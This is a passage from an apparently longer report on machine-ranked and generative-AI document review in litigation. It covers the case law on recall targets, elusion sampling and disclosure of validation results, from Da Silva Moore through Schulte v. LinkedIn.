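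Inconsistency could be a third explanation. Cormack and Grossman cite an archivist who judged the same documents at two different times, and whose judgments overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the category. If the Redgrave expert had been that consistent, rereading the whole sample without any AI would have added between 8 and 18 responsive documents and dropped about as many. Ten changes are within that range, although he reread only 151 documents. Having him also reread some of the 151 without the AI's reasons could have separated the effects.

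The dispute hardly affects the comparison between the two reviews. If all ten changes were right, the AI found 74 of 83 responsive documents, or 89%. The CAL review found between 47 and 57 of them, depending on how the contract lawyers had coded the ten, so its recall was 57% to 69%, at least 20 points below the AI's. But the second look could only help the AI's score, because it covered only documents that the AI had marked responsive. The expert did not recheck the roughly 767 documents that both he and the AI had rejected, and some of those may have been responsive.

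According to Cameron, the working paper suggests showing the AI's reasons to the person who checks its labels, the same arrangement that changed the expert's mind. Cameron worries about automation bias, the tendency to check something less carefully when it looks polished. Keeling's advice to use the AI as a "second lens" could improve a production. But if the same person's revised codes were later used to measure the AI's recall, the score would partly reflect how convincing the AI is.

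Cameron's interest is more intellectual than commercial. His forthcoming article is about how to validate AI-assisted legal work, and this criticism supports its argument. He also disputes the title of the researchers' own article about the study, *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*. He thinks the study shows that AI can do TAR better than one conventional setup, but doesn't show how well AI does harder work such as summarising evidence.

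He proposes repeating the experiment in both directions, with a second, independent expert having the final say on which changes were corrections. In 2021, Grossman and Cormack had already suggested another way to make the standard more consistent, which was to use the majority vote of three experts. They estimate that this would achieve about 75% recall and 75% precision when judged by another expert, compared with about 65% for one expert alone. At 25 documents an hour, three experts could each code the same sample of 1,000 in 120 hours in total, about a tenth of the time the contract lawyers spent on the CAL review.

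## Court rulings that accepted machine-ranked review, and the recall they asked for

Whether a judge would accept a review because it matches what contract lawyers would have found depends on what counts as a reasonable search. Judges have been ruling on that question for machine-ranked review since 2012, and none of the leading US opinions requires a particular level of recall.

### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis

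Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved TAR in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) and believed he was the first judge to do so in an opinion. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL, alleging that the company kept women in junior jobs. The employee accounts MSL had agreed to search held about three million emails.

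Peck had published an article in favour of the software a few months earlier, and he referred the parties to that article at their first conference. Both sides accepted TAR in principle, so he did not have to order anyone to use it, but they disagreed about how MSL should use it and when to stop.

MSL first proposed to train the software and then have lawyers read only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at about $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many responsive documents would rank below the cutoff. He said the stopping point would depend on "what the statistics show for the results".

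He attached the protocol that he eventually approved to his opinion. It had five steps:

1. MSL's lawyers code a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection, to give a baseline for calculating recall and precision.
2. Senior lawyers add training documents from keyword searches, including 4,000 from searches that the plaintiffs suggested.
3. The software ranks the collection, the lawyers code at least 500 of the documents it suggests, and the software retrains. They do this seven times, but MSL can stop sooner if a round changes the predicted number of relevant documents by less than 5% and turns up no new "hot" (highly relevant) ones.
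4. The lawyers code a random sample of 2,399 documents from those the software has excluded as irrelevant.
5. The lawyers read everything the software predicts is relevant and produce what they agree is relevant. If that is more than 40,000 documents, MSL can ask the court to limit the work or make the plaintiffs pay for some of it.

MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it coded in the first four steps, including the irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs could dispute any of the codes. They had five days to object after seeing the final sample, and MSL did not have to start the last step until the parties or the court had settled the objections. Peck added that if the software was still unstable after seven rounds, he might order more rounds, or "whatever it takes to stabilize the system".

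Few later protocols have been as open as this one, but it has weaknesses as a measurement. The sample size of 2,399 was set to give a margin of ±2%, which is 60,000 documents in a collection of three million. According to Peck's account, the first sample also helped to train the software, so it is a poor test of the software's accuracy.

The protocol also had no pass mark for the sample of excluded documents. If 24 of the 2,399 (1%) had been relevant, the estimate would have been about 30,000 missed documents. Recall would then have been only about 57%, even if all of MSL's top 40,000 had been relevant. If the sample had contained no relevant documents, up to about 3,700 could still have been missing.

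The lawyers would code that sample before their final reading, so it could show what the software had missed but not what the lawyers later rejected. The Redgrave review lost most of its documents in that final reading.

### The plaintiffs' objections

The plaintiffs had agreed to TAR in principle but objected to the protocol, and Peck answered three of their arguments in the opinion.

The plaintiffs argued that MSL's lawyers could not certify the production as "complete" and "correct", which they said Rule 26(g) required. Peck replied that those words apply only to initial disclosures, and that the rule holds responses to discovery requests to a standard of proportionality. He added that with over three million emails, no lawyer could honestly certify that a production was complete, whatever the search method.

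They also argued that Peck should have tested the software under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, which require judges to keep unreliable expert testimony from juries. Peck replied that these rules concern evidence at trial, and that whether a jury can see an email depends on the email itself, not on how someone found it.

As a result, MSL never had to prove scientifically that its method worked. The parties' technical experts spoke at the hearings without being under oath, though Peck noted that the plaintiffs had never asked him to swear them in. In *Plaintiff Objections* (2012), the plaintiffs wrote that formal evidence would have shown that the method was unreliable, and they cited TREC's work on testing search methods. Peck cited research based on TREC data for the opposite conclusion. He wrote that computer searches were "at least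 as accurate, if not more so, than manual review", relying on the studies by Roitblat and colleagues and by Grossman and Cormack. That is a fair summary of their conclusions, but the studies are weaker evidence than he suggested.

The plaintiffs' best argument was that the protocol did not state how many relevant documents the final sample could contain. Without a number, they wrote, the court was "simply kicking the can down the road". Peck agreed that he was putting off the decision and thought he was right to do so, because he did not yet know how many documents MSL would produce, what they would cost, or whether the case would become a class action. He also cared about which documents turned up in the sample, since a single hot document might be reason to retrain the software and several that added nothing to the case might not.

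District Judge Andrew Carter upheld Peck's orders in April 2012, as reported in eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*. A law firm's memo, *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), describes his ruling as procedural, cautious and short of a general endorsement.

### The responding party chooses

In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (2015), Judge Peck cited about ten decisions and wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. One of those decisions was the US Tax Court's 2014 ruling in *Dynamo Holdings*. The judge in that case compared choosing software to choosing between a paralegal and a senior attorney, and said courts do not normally make such choices for the parties. The tax authority could return to court if it believed the eventual production was incomplete and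 could support that belief.

Parties can give up this freedom by agreement. In a Nevada case that Peck cites, the judge refused to let an insurer switch to TAR because it had already agreed to search by keyword and have people read the results. But a Tennessee judge allowed a similar switch.

Peck also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because parties would avoid it if they expected to spend more arguing about it than it would save them. His concern about incentives is reasonable, but producing parties rarely estimated recall for the older methods, so holding TAR to the same standard could mean not measuring recall at all.

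Judges disagreed about whether a producing party had to reveal its training documents. Some required it, while a judge in Indiana found no authority that would let him order it. Judge Peck thought the requesting party could protect itself in other ways, such as an estimate of recall at the end of the review, samples of the rejected documents, and a search for gaps in what it received.

The Redgrave and Irish results make that substitute look weaker than it did in 2015, because a recall estimate can be badly wrong when the same reviewers' mistakes affect both the review and the test. Seeing the coded documents can expose such mistakes. In the Tennessee case, the parties told the judge in January 2015 that some responsive training documents had been coded nonresponsive.

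Rio Tinto and Vale agreed to share their training documents, so Peck did not have to decide whether they were required to. Their protocol required each party to take one sample of the documents its search terms removed and another of those the software classified as nonresponsive. From the second sample, each party had to report "the implied rate of Recall". It only had to hand over the responsive documents in that sample, so the other side could not check whether the reporting party's lawyers had wrongly rejected any of the rest. The protocol also defined recall as the share of responsive documents that the software identified, so responsive documents that it found but reviewers later rejected did not count as missed.

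Rio Tinto's lawyers told the court in a letter that, as a final test, they would sample the documents coded nonresponsive and finish if the share that turned out to be responsive was "within the margin of error". If this meant the protocol's 2%, the test was very weak, because in a collection where 2% of the documents are responsive, a review that found none of them would pass about half the time. Rio Tinto's earlier checks of recall and precision would have caught a review that bad.

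In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), Pauline Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination after it demoted her, asked the court to force the city to use TAR. The city preferred keyword searches because it was worried about cost and doubted that the two sides could work together on training documents. Peck's answer to Hyles's request was "a decisive 'NO.'"

He agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper and better, and wrote that he would have liked the city to use it. But he followed a principle of the Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidelines judges often cite, that the responding party is best placed to choose its own methods. He wrote that the standard was whether the search results were "reasonable and proportional", not whether they were perfect or came from the best tool. He thought refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable, but that the time had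 not yet come.

Peck therefore allowed a method that he accepted might find less than the alternative, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed minimum for recall. Hyles could still ask for a new search if she showed that the city's production was deficient. The Sedona principles put the burden of proof on the requesting party, and a deficiency is hard to prove without access to the unread documents.

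Judges have occasionally gone beyond approving predictive coding. In a 2012 Delaware case about the Hooters restaurant chain, neither side had asked to use it, but the judge told both to use it or explain why not. They later agreed that only the defendant would use it.

### Ireland and the United Kingdom

The Irish High Court considered technology-assisted review (TAR) in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Ltd and Others v Quinn and Others* (2015). The successor to the failed Anglo Irish Bank claimed that the defendants had conspired to take €455 million of its property. A keyword search had found 1.7 million documents, and 680,809 were left after the bank removed duplicates and documents in other languages. The bank's expert expected that people would have to read less than 10% of the remaining documents with TAR.

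The bank's solicitor estimated that reading everything would take ten experienced reviewers nine months and cost €2 million. The defendants' expert thought ten reviewers could do it in 113 days for €220,000. Each reviewer would then have to read about 600 documents a day, or 75 an hour over an eight-hour day. Reviewers in the 2006 exercise described earlier averaged 25 an hour.

The defendants argued that TAR would not capture every relevant document, and that the Irish rules required a party to aim for 100%. According to a case summary by Decisis, Mr Justice Fullam found that the rules did not require manual review, and that for large collections TAR was at least as accurate as manual review and probably more so. HSF Kramer's *Irish court endorses use of predictive coding for disclosure* (2015) notes that he also rejected the demand that people read every document the keywords had found.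 A&L Goodbody's *Technology Assisted Review in e-Discovery Endorsed by the Irish Court of Appeal* reports that the Court of Appeal later approved the use of TAR.

In England, where lawyers call discovery "disclosure", a court first approved TAR in *Pyrrho v MWB* (2016). The parties had agreed to use it on 3.1 million documents, subject to the court's approval, according to A&L Goodbody's *English and Irish Courts clear the way to use technology* (2016). Master Matthews, the procedural judge, listed ten factors in favour and none of any weight against, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process*. One factor in favour was the lack of evidence that predictive coding was less accurate than the alternatives. Later that year, in *Brown v BCA Trading*, the High Court ordered predictive coding although the parties disagreed about it.

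The newest of these rulings concerns generative AI. It comes from the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the UK's specialist court for competition cases, in *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025). The claimant represents an estimated 46.6 million Facebook users and seeks about £3 billion over Meta's use of their data.

The claimant, who was requesting the documents, wanted more automation. Her expert, Gary Foster, described a review with Relativity's aiR in which people would read every document the tool scored as relevant, some of the borderline ones, and a quality-control sample of the rest. She argued that this would make the review cheaper and so weaken Meta's complaint that her requests were disproportionate.

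Meta proposed to narrow the collection with search terms and then use CAL. Its expert, Paul Burton, said that aiR could process only about 250,000 documents per run, so Meta would have to split the collection. Its solicitor, Kim Dietzel, called the generative approach "experimental" and knew of no English case in which such tools had replaced people at the first stage of review.

The tribunal found Meta's plan "workable" but declined to require any particular tool. It left the choice to a designated solicitor at Meta's law firm, who is responsible to the tribunal for the whole exercise. It suggested that this solicitor should ideally not be on the team arguing the case. The tribunal did not consider tools like aiR "generally inappropriate", given the human checks that Foster had described. *The Use of AI in Disclosure*, an article by Ellie Mills for the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that the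 tribunal did not regard AI as experimental when it supplements human review, and recognised that cheaper review might change which searches are proportionate. Tribunal rulings do not bind the High Court, which has yet to rule on the use of language models for review.

Neither side's plan, as the tribunal describes it, included a recall target. Foster's reviewers would stop reading borderline documents when the software predicted that a "negligible number" of relevant ones remained, and Burton's would stop at a point of diminishing returns.

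### How much the rulings prove

These decisions are good evidence of what judges will accept, but not of how well the software works. Peck approved MSL's protocol before MSL had finished training its software, so he could not have known what recall it would reach. In *Rio Tinto* he approved an agreement after telling the parties it was "somewhat vague and generic". In both cases, as in *Pyrrho*, the parties had already agreed to use TAR.

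The rulings also drew on one another, so a long list of approvals adds less support than it seems to. Fullam quoted Peck's explanation of the technology at length, Matthews relied on both, and in *Hyles* Peck cited the Irish and English decisions as a sign that approval had "gone international".

Most reviews never come before a judge, and a judge who does see one has only the evidence the parties chose to present. Requesting parties cannot complain about missing documents they do not notice, so the absence of rulings against TAR is weak evidence that productions were nearly complete.

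### Recall targets

No federal rule sets a required level of recall. The protocol in *Rio Tinto* required the parties to report recall but set no minimum, and the protocol in *Da Silva Moore* required only the sample needed to calculate it.

Parties have sometimes proposed a recall target themselves. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a 2012 Virginia case, the party using TAR proposed 75%. In *Dynamo Holdings*, the tax authority chose 95%, and only about 3% of the documents it then received were responsive. A 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* litigation described 70% to 80% recall as consistent with an adequate review, but did not treat any figure as decisive.

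The 70% to 80% range probably became usual because it is close to the best recall that researchers had measured. Nobody seems to have derived it from a legal principle. The machine-assisted teams in the TREC 2009 exercise averaged 77%, against 59% for the human reviewers, and Voorhees had estimated a practical ceiling of about 65%. A party that reports 75% can therefore claim to have done at least as well as people reading everything. Lawyers also had 75% in mind long before TAR, because it was the goal of the searchers in Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment.

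The claim holds only if both figures measure the same thing. If software finds 75% of the responsive documents and reviewers then accept 66% of those, as the contract lawyers did in the Redgrave study, the requesting party receives about half. A target should therefore specify whether it covers the software alone, the software and reviewers together, or the whole process from collection onwards.

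Parties also have to decide when to set the target. Setting it in advance keeps a team from picking a standard it already knows it has met. A target set late may also be hard to enforce, because the producing party has spent most of its money by the time the final sample is ready, and a judge may hesitate to make it start again. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck noted that judges had refused to force TAR on two companies that had each already spent over $1 million on other searches.

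In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck argued for waiting until the software was trained to set a recall target. Before training, nobody knows how many responsive documents there are or how many irrelevant ones people must read to find them, so a target of 80% might be affordable for one collection but far too expensive for another. Recall also gives every document equal weight, so a review could reach 80% and still miss the email that decides the case.

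The arguments are partly compatible. The parties could agree in advance on the sample, on who will code it blind, and on a provisional target. The producing party would then have to justify stopping short of the target, and the requesting party could ask for more if the sample contained a hot document. Peck's protocol fixed the sample size but not who would code the sample blind or what the target would be. Its 5% rule for ending the training early measured whether the software's predictions had stopped changing, but predictions can stop changing and still be wrong.

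### Why the target is not 100%

The last responsive documents cost far more to find than the first. In the hypothetical collection of 10,000 documents described earlier, reviewers read 1,000 and found 400 of the 500 responsive ones. At MSL's price of $5 a document, each responsive document cost $12.50 to find. Finding the remaining 100 could require reading the other 9,000 documents, which would cost $450 for each responsive one. Good software would rank many of the 100 near the top of those 9,000, but the engineer's email about squealing might be near the bottom.

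Review can be too expensive in a large case even if the ranking is excellent. In the article that he quotes in *Da Silva Moore*, Peck imagined software that placed 97% of the relevant documents in the top 20% of the collection. For MSL, the top 20% would have been 600,000 emails, which would have cost $3 million to read. MSL wanted to spend $200,000 on its final review.

Reading everything would not achieve 100% either, because reviewers make mistakes and so do the experts who check them.

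A party may stop short of 100% recall, and how far short depends on what is at stake. Spending $45,000 to read the last 9,000 documents might be reasonable in a lawsuit over deaths caused by brake failure, but not in a dispute over one unpaid invoice.

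## Court rulings on how the missed documents must be checked

A party that reports 75% recall has estimated it from a sample, and the estimate depends on which documents it sampled and who read them. Since 2018, US judges have ruled on these choices in some detail, often with the help of special masters, outside lawyers whom courts appoint to manage disputes. Several have decided that sampling only the unread documents is not enough. Judges disagree more about how much of the sampling results the requesting party may see.

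### The Broiler Chicken order

The most influential procedure comes from a lawsuit in which buyers accused chicken producers of conspiring to raise prices. Jeffrey Gilbert, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, set it out in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). Grossman was the special master in the case. The procedure begins once a producing party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents:

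1. The party divides its documents into those coded responsive, those that a person read and coded not responsive, and those that nobody read because of the software's ranking.
2. It draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these three layers.
3. It shuffles the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of their layer or earlier code. A lawyer who knows the case then codes them all. This expert may have worked on the original review.
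4. It estimates recall from the expert's codes.
5. It gives the other side and the special master the recall calculation and a table listing all 3,000 documents, with each one's layer and the expert's code. It also hands over every responsive, unprivileged document in the sample that it had not already produced.
6. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they disagree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the judge to review the decision.

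The recall formula is:

recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

Each number is an estimate from one layer's sample, and "wrongly rejected" is the one that an elusion-only estimate leaves out.

The order treats manual review the same way. A party whose reviewers read everything has no unread documents, so it samples 500 documents coded responsive and 2,500 coded not responsive. Peck had worried that courts would hold TAR to a higher standard than older methods, and this order avoids that by testing both.

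Gilbert's guideline of 70% to 80% recall assumed that an expert had coded the sample blind. He also wanted the parties to look at what the missed documents contained. The review had to continue if the rejected and unread layers still held many responsive documents that were neither marginal nor duplicates of documents already found.

The procedure has two gaps. First, it covers only the documents left after the search terms were applied, and the order simply assumes that this set is adequate. Second, the producing party supplies the expert, and the other side never sees the sampled documents that the expert rejected. If the reviewers and the expert read a request in the same narrow way, measured recall will be high, and the table will not show why.

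### Counting search terms and reviewer mistakes

Both gaps came up in a lawsuit accusing chemical companies of conspiring to raise the price of diisocyanates, raw materials for polyurethane foam. Five defendants had collected more than 10 million documents. The court appointed James Francis, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, and he gave his advice in *Report and Recommendation* (2021).

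The defendants planned to apply search terms and then use CAL until they had found an estimated 70% of the responsive documents. They would check the result with an elusion sample. The plaintiffs wanted the *Broiler Chicken* layers plus a fourth layer for documents the search terms had removed.

| Layer | *Broiler Chicken*, TAR | *Broiler Chicken*, manual review | *Diisocyanates*, plaintiffs' proposal |
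|---|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Coded not responsive | 500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Never read | 2,000 | – | 1,500 |
| Removed by search terms | – | – | 1,500 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Francis recommended that the court reject both plans. He thought it "plainly unreasonable" to estimate recall for the TAR stage alone, because a party could then report 70% recall even if its search terms and TAR together found fewer than half of the responsive documents.

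He also criticised the defendants for ignoring the last batches of the CAL review. If those batches contain only routine invoices, further reading is probably not worth the cost, but if they contain important documents, the review should continue. This is a sensible check on documents near the cutoff, but it cannot detect a document that the software ranked far below them, as it might rank the engineer's email about squealing.

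Francis also thought the plaintiffs had asked for too much. They wanted each review to continue until two batches in a row contained no more than 5% to 10% responsive documents, none of them new or more than marginally relevant. He thought a rigid rule could force a party to keep reading worthless invoices. He also declined to make the defendants count their reviewers' mistakes, because courts had generally not required it and it was too late to fix the mistakes by the time anyone calculated recall. He wrote that responsible parties check their reviewers' work during the review. If 70% was a reasonable recall target with those mistakes counted, the court could ask for 72% or 75% without them.

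An adjustment of two to five points is too small if the reviewers are as inaccurate as those in the Redgrave study, who accepted about 66% of the responsive documents they read. With such reviewers, even software that found every responsive document would lead to only about 66% of them being produced. Parties can sometimes still correct the problem, since Gilbert's order told them to continue the review if the rejected layer contained too much responsive material.

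Francis also criticized the defendants' search terms. These matched between 29% and 55% of each company's documents, while the plaintiffs' matched between 67% and 87%. The defendants had not tested what their narrower terms would miss. They wanted "in person" to count as a match only if a competitor's name also appeared, but Francis pointed out that someone arranging a secret meeting is as likely to write that they are seeing "Joe" as to name the competitor. But he did not impose the plaintiffs' terms, because a producing party may choose any reasonable method, and the defendants could still come up with one.

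### Two responsive documents in 2,397

*Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute about neck fans, shows that a low elusion rate can settle little. Philip Favro, the special master, describes the case in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023). Deal Genius had used keywords rather than TAR to search its email. It then had to sample its null set, which in this case included the emails no search had matched and those reviewers had rejected.

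The null set held 590,706 documents. Deal Genius read a random 2,397 and found two responsive ones, for an elusion rate of 0.08%. That implies about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,800. (Favro's figure is about 530, because he applied the rounded rate to a null set that had since grown to 662,502.)

Favro did not calculate recall, which depends heavily on which documents count as found. Deal Genius had just produced 54 documents after redoing its searches. If only those count, recall would be about 10%. But earlier corrections had already led it to produce well over 2,000 more. With 2,000 of those included, recall would be about 81%, with a range from 54% to 97%.

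O2COOL asked for one more search, which combined terms for the fan with the names of two people outside the case. It returned 28 documents, all of which Deal Genius agreed were relevant. O2COOL then asked for a broader version, which matched 18 new documents, or 50 with their attachments and related emails. Deal Genius refused to review them, but Favro ordered it to do so and to produce any that were relevant, because reviewing 50 documents would be little burden.

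He also doubted the elusion test, partly because its sample included none of the 28 documents. That is weak evidence against the test, because the sample covered about 0.4% of the null set and so had an 89% chance of containing none of them. The search result fits the original estimate of several hundred missed documents quite well, and the 0.08% figure did not mean that there was nothing left to find.

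His other complaint was stronger. Deal Genius had collected two people's entire mailboxes, although the court had asked for only about four years of email. The extra messages enlarged the null set and lowered the elusion rate without reducing the number of missed documents. They also made the estimate less precise. If half the null set was outside the date range, removing that half first would have raised the number of responsive documents in a sample of the same size from two to about four.

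Favro mentioned that parties might agree to stop searching once elusion falls below a benchmark such as 2%, but he warned against relying on such a benchmark when relevant documents are rare. In this case, stopping at 2% could have left about 11,800 relevant documents unfound, more than five times as many as Deal Genius had produced.

### Letting the other side read the sample

In *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on how Uber should search its files in a group of lawsuits over sexual assaults on passengers. Both sides had proposed sampling the documents people had coded as well as the unread ones, so they mostly disagreed about who could check the result. Uber wanted to decide for itself whether more review was needed after the sampling.

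The court sided with the passengers and allowed reviewers they chose to read every unprivileged document in the sample, including those Uber had coded not responsive, without seeing Uber's codes. The two sides would log their disagreements and bring any they could not resolve to the court. This closes one of the gaps in the *Broiler Chicken* procedure, because the requesting party can now detect when the producing party's expert interprets relevance narrowly. It could also be slow, because competent reviewers often disagree about relevance.

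The court also adopted the passengers' stopping rule. Uber had to keep reviewing until at least two batches in a row, totalling 1,000 documents or more, contained no more than 10% responsive documents. At that yield, reviewers read ten documents for each responsive one they find, which would cost $50 at the $5 a document in *Da Silva Moore*. Uber could use search terms before TAR, but the order called for a check of end-to-end recall, measured against the whole collection before any search terms were applied.

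The passengers had also wanted the parties to discuss remedies if recall was below 80%, and Uber argued that no TAR method was likely to reach that figure. The court kept recall below 80% as a reason for the parties to talk, but added that even an estimate below 70% would not necessarily mean the review was inadequate.

### The Insulin Pricing order

A year later, in April 2025, Rukhsanah Singh, a magistrate judge in New Jersey, heard a similar dispute in a case about insulin prices. The plaintiffs objected to the TAR plan of Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits for insurers and employers. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* describes each ruling.

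Express Scripts wanted to validate its CAL review by applying the *Broiler Chicken* formulas to an "elusion set" that left out documents its lawyers had checked for quality. A formula's term for reviewers' mistakes is of little use if the sample omits the documents where those mistakes would appear. Singh ordered the company to use the *Broiler Chicken* validation process and recall calculation, and to sample from every document subject to TAR, because its method risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" (quoted in Exterro's *Court Clarifies Flexibility and Transparency in TAR Protocol Disputes*).

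Singh gave Express Scripts more freedom on the other questions. The plaintiffs wanted the 10% stopping rule from the Uber case, but Singh thought it better to choose a stopping point during the review, when the parties could see how many responsive documents were still turning up and what it cost to find them. Singh also declined to set a binding recall target. The company had committed to aim for at least 70%, which was reasonable enough at that stage, and the parties had agreed to discuss whether the result was adequate after validation.

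The final sample is very important because a party that chooses its stopping point as it goes can stop whenever its recall estimate looks good, and repeated checks tend to overstate recall. A blind sample of all the documents, drawn after the review ends, corrects for this, provided the party doesn't keep drawing new samples until one passes.

Express Scripts also wanted the option, late in the review, to train the software only on codes that a second lawyer had checked. The plaintiffs objected, and Singh cited Grossman's opinion against "cherry-picking" training examples. The company had to use all its reviewers' codes for most of the review and give notice before switching to only the checked codes. Singh found it too early to decide whether the company must reveal which layer each sampled document came from. Without that information, the plaintiffs cannot recalculate recall themselves,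 because a document from a large layer represents many more documents than one from a small layer.

Grossman had a role in all four of these disputes. She was special master in *Broiler Chicken*, the plaintiffs' expert in *Diisocyanates* and Uber's expert in the passenger cases, and Singh relied on her opinion in *Insulin Pricing*. Her influence therefore explains much of the agreement among the rulings. The Redgrave and Irish results, in which elusion samples overstated recall, are a better reason to sample all the layers, although she worked on the Irish project too.

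Some parties now agree to use the layers. In an antitrust case against Zelis and several large health insurers, the two sides disagreed about how to validate TAR, but told the court in a *Joint Progress Report* (2026) that they had resolved the dispute. Under their protocol, they divide the documents into the same three layers and sample 400 documents from each of the first two.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

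The requesting party did much worse in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a class action by subscribers who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional social networking. LinkedIn told them in May 2026 that it would run 25 search strings on the files of 19 custodians and then have Relativity's aiR label whatever matched. aiR would make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and people would check samples from each category of label. The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to label.

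The subscribers asked the court to ban the search strings, make LinkedIn run aiR on all the custodians' files, and make it disclose elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the model's output. Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in California, denied all three requests in an order she signed on June 30, 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes the order at length.

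She noted that the subscribers had not shown that any of the search strings were too narrow. Two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, so processing everything would have been expensive even with a language model used for the review. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, she relied on earlier rulings that let parties apply search terms before TAR. But she told the two sides to discuss the strings and let the subscribers return to court if they could not agree.

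Beeler gave two reasons for her ruling on the estimates. First, the parties' existing discovery order required them only to disclose that they intended to use TAR. She treated aiR as a form of TAR, and LinkedIn had disclosed it. Second, the subscribers had to identify a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production before they could investigate how it was made. They had pointed only to the size of the set that aiR would label, 204,444 documents, and she held that this number alone was not evidence of a deficiency.

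ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that Peck and a colleague consider this the first federal decision to accept generative AI making the final decisions on responsiveness. It is a weak precedent on that point because the subscribers never objected to the model making those decisions, so Beeler did not have to rule on the question, and her order does not bind other courts.

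The result also depended on the wording of the discovery order. The Zelis protocol, for instance, defines TAR as machine learning based on reviewers' coding decisions, which would probably exclude a model that works from a prompt. The parties would then have to negotiate separate terms for such a model, as the two sides in *James v. Cerebras Systems* did. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), their agreed protocol governs generative AI as its own category of document review.

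### Who can show a deficiency

Under Beeler's rule, a requesting party can get an elusion estimate only by showing that the production is deficient, but an elusion estimate is one of the main ways to find out whether it is. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party has the documents needed to calculate one.

A requesting party can still look for gaps in what it receives. If the brake company produces a colleague's reply to the engineer but not the engineer's email, the plaintiffs can ask where it went. They might also obtain the email from a supplier or a government investigation, or notice that an important employee's messages stop for a month. These methods work when a missing document leaves a trace, but the plaintiffs would see no gap if the software rejected the whole conversation.

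The elusion estimate would have been more informative in *Schulte* than in most CAL reviews, where people make the final decisions. LinkedIn's model made those decisions, so nearly all the responsive documents it missed would be among those it labelled not responsive, where a sample could find them. The estimate would still not cover documents that the search strings had removed.

Lawyers call this kind of request "discovery on discovery" because it investigates how the other side searched instead of the facts of the case. Courts have several reasons to resist it. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, stress that it rarely bears on who should win. For example, LinkedIn's elusion rate would not help a jury decide whether the company is a monopolist. They also argue that a producing party knows its own files best,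 and that general unease about its method should not be enough to justify inspecting it. All three work at Paul, Weiss, a firm that often defends large companies.

Each answer about a search can prompt another question, and a party could use these questions to make a lawsuit too expensive to defend. Francis noted in his report that checking the rejected documents may mean showing the other side some that are not responsive, which the rules do not entitle it to see. Rule 26(g) already requires lawyers to certify that they conducted a reasonable inquiry, with sanctions if they did not.

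These are good reasons to refuse a broad investigation, such as questioning employees about how they chose search terms, but weaker reasons to withhold a few numbers. An elusion rate does not reveal the contents of any document, and reading a sample of 1,500 documents would take about 60 hours at 25 an hour. LinkedIn already had people checking samples from each category, so it may have had most of the necessary data.

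Another judge in the same district reached a different result the day after the court filed Beeler's order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing Uber, which was using TAR with a 75% recall target. The FTC expected Uber to produce about 72,000 documents in all, which it considered far too few, while Uber expected to produce about 156,000. Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents responsive. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, but the FTC suspected that the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

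eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 unprivileged documents that its reviewers had marked not responsive in the first training set. He wrote that there was "no real way" to settle the dispute "without data". If the FTC found a problem, the court could order Uber to retrain the software.

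Uber had argued that the documents were protected because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that the responsive documents would then be protected too, so no party would ever have to produce anything. He refused to raise the recall target to 85%, since Uber's deadline was only 11 days away.

A sample of 300 is small but could expose a serious problem. If the FTC showed that 15 of the 300 were responsive, about 5% of the documents reviewers rejected should have been accepted. Reviewers would be missing 4.5 responsive documents for every 10 they accepted, and recognising only about 69% of the responsive documents they read.

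Hixson's approach is the more convincing of the two. The FTC had not proved a deficiency either, but it had a specific disagreement that a small sample could help resolve. The subscribers in *Schulte* had offered little beyond the number of documents and might have done better with a narrower request. Even so, requiring a party to show that something is missing before it can see the estimates will tend to protect the reviews whose mistakes are hardest to detect.

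### The incentive to miss documents

The producing party has a financial reason to stop reviewing early and a legal reason to hope that damaging documents stay unfound. It also makes most of the decisions that affect its recall estimate. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022), by Neel Guha, Peter Henderson and Diego Zambrano, catalogues how TAR can go wrong through mistakes or deliberate abuse, and concludes that abuse is possible but the right review procedures can prevent it.

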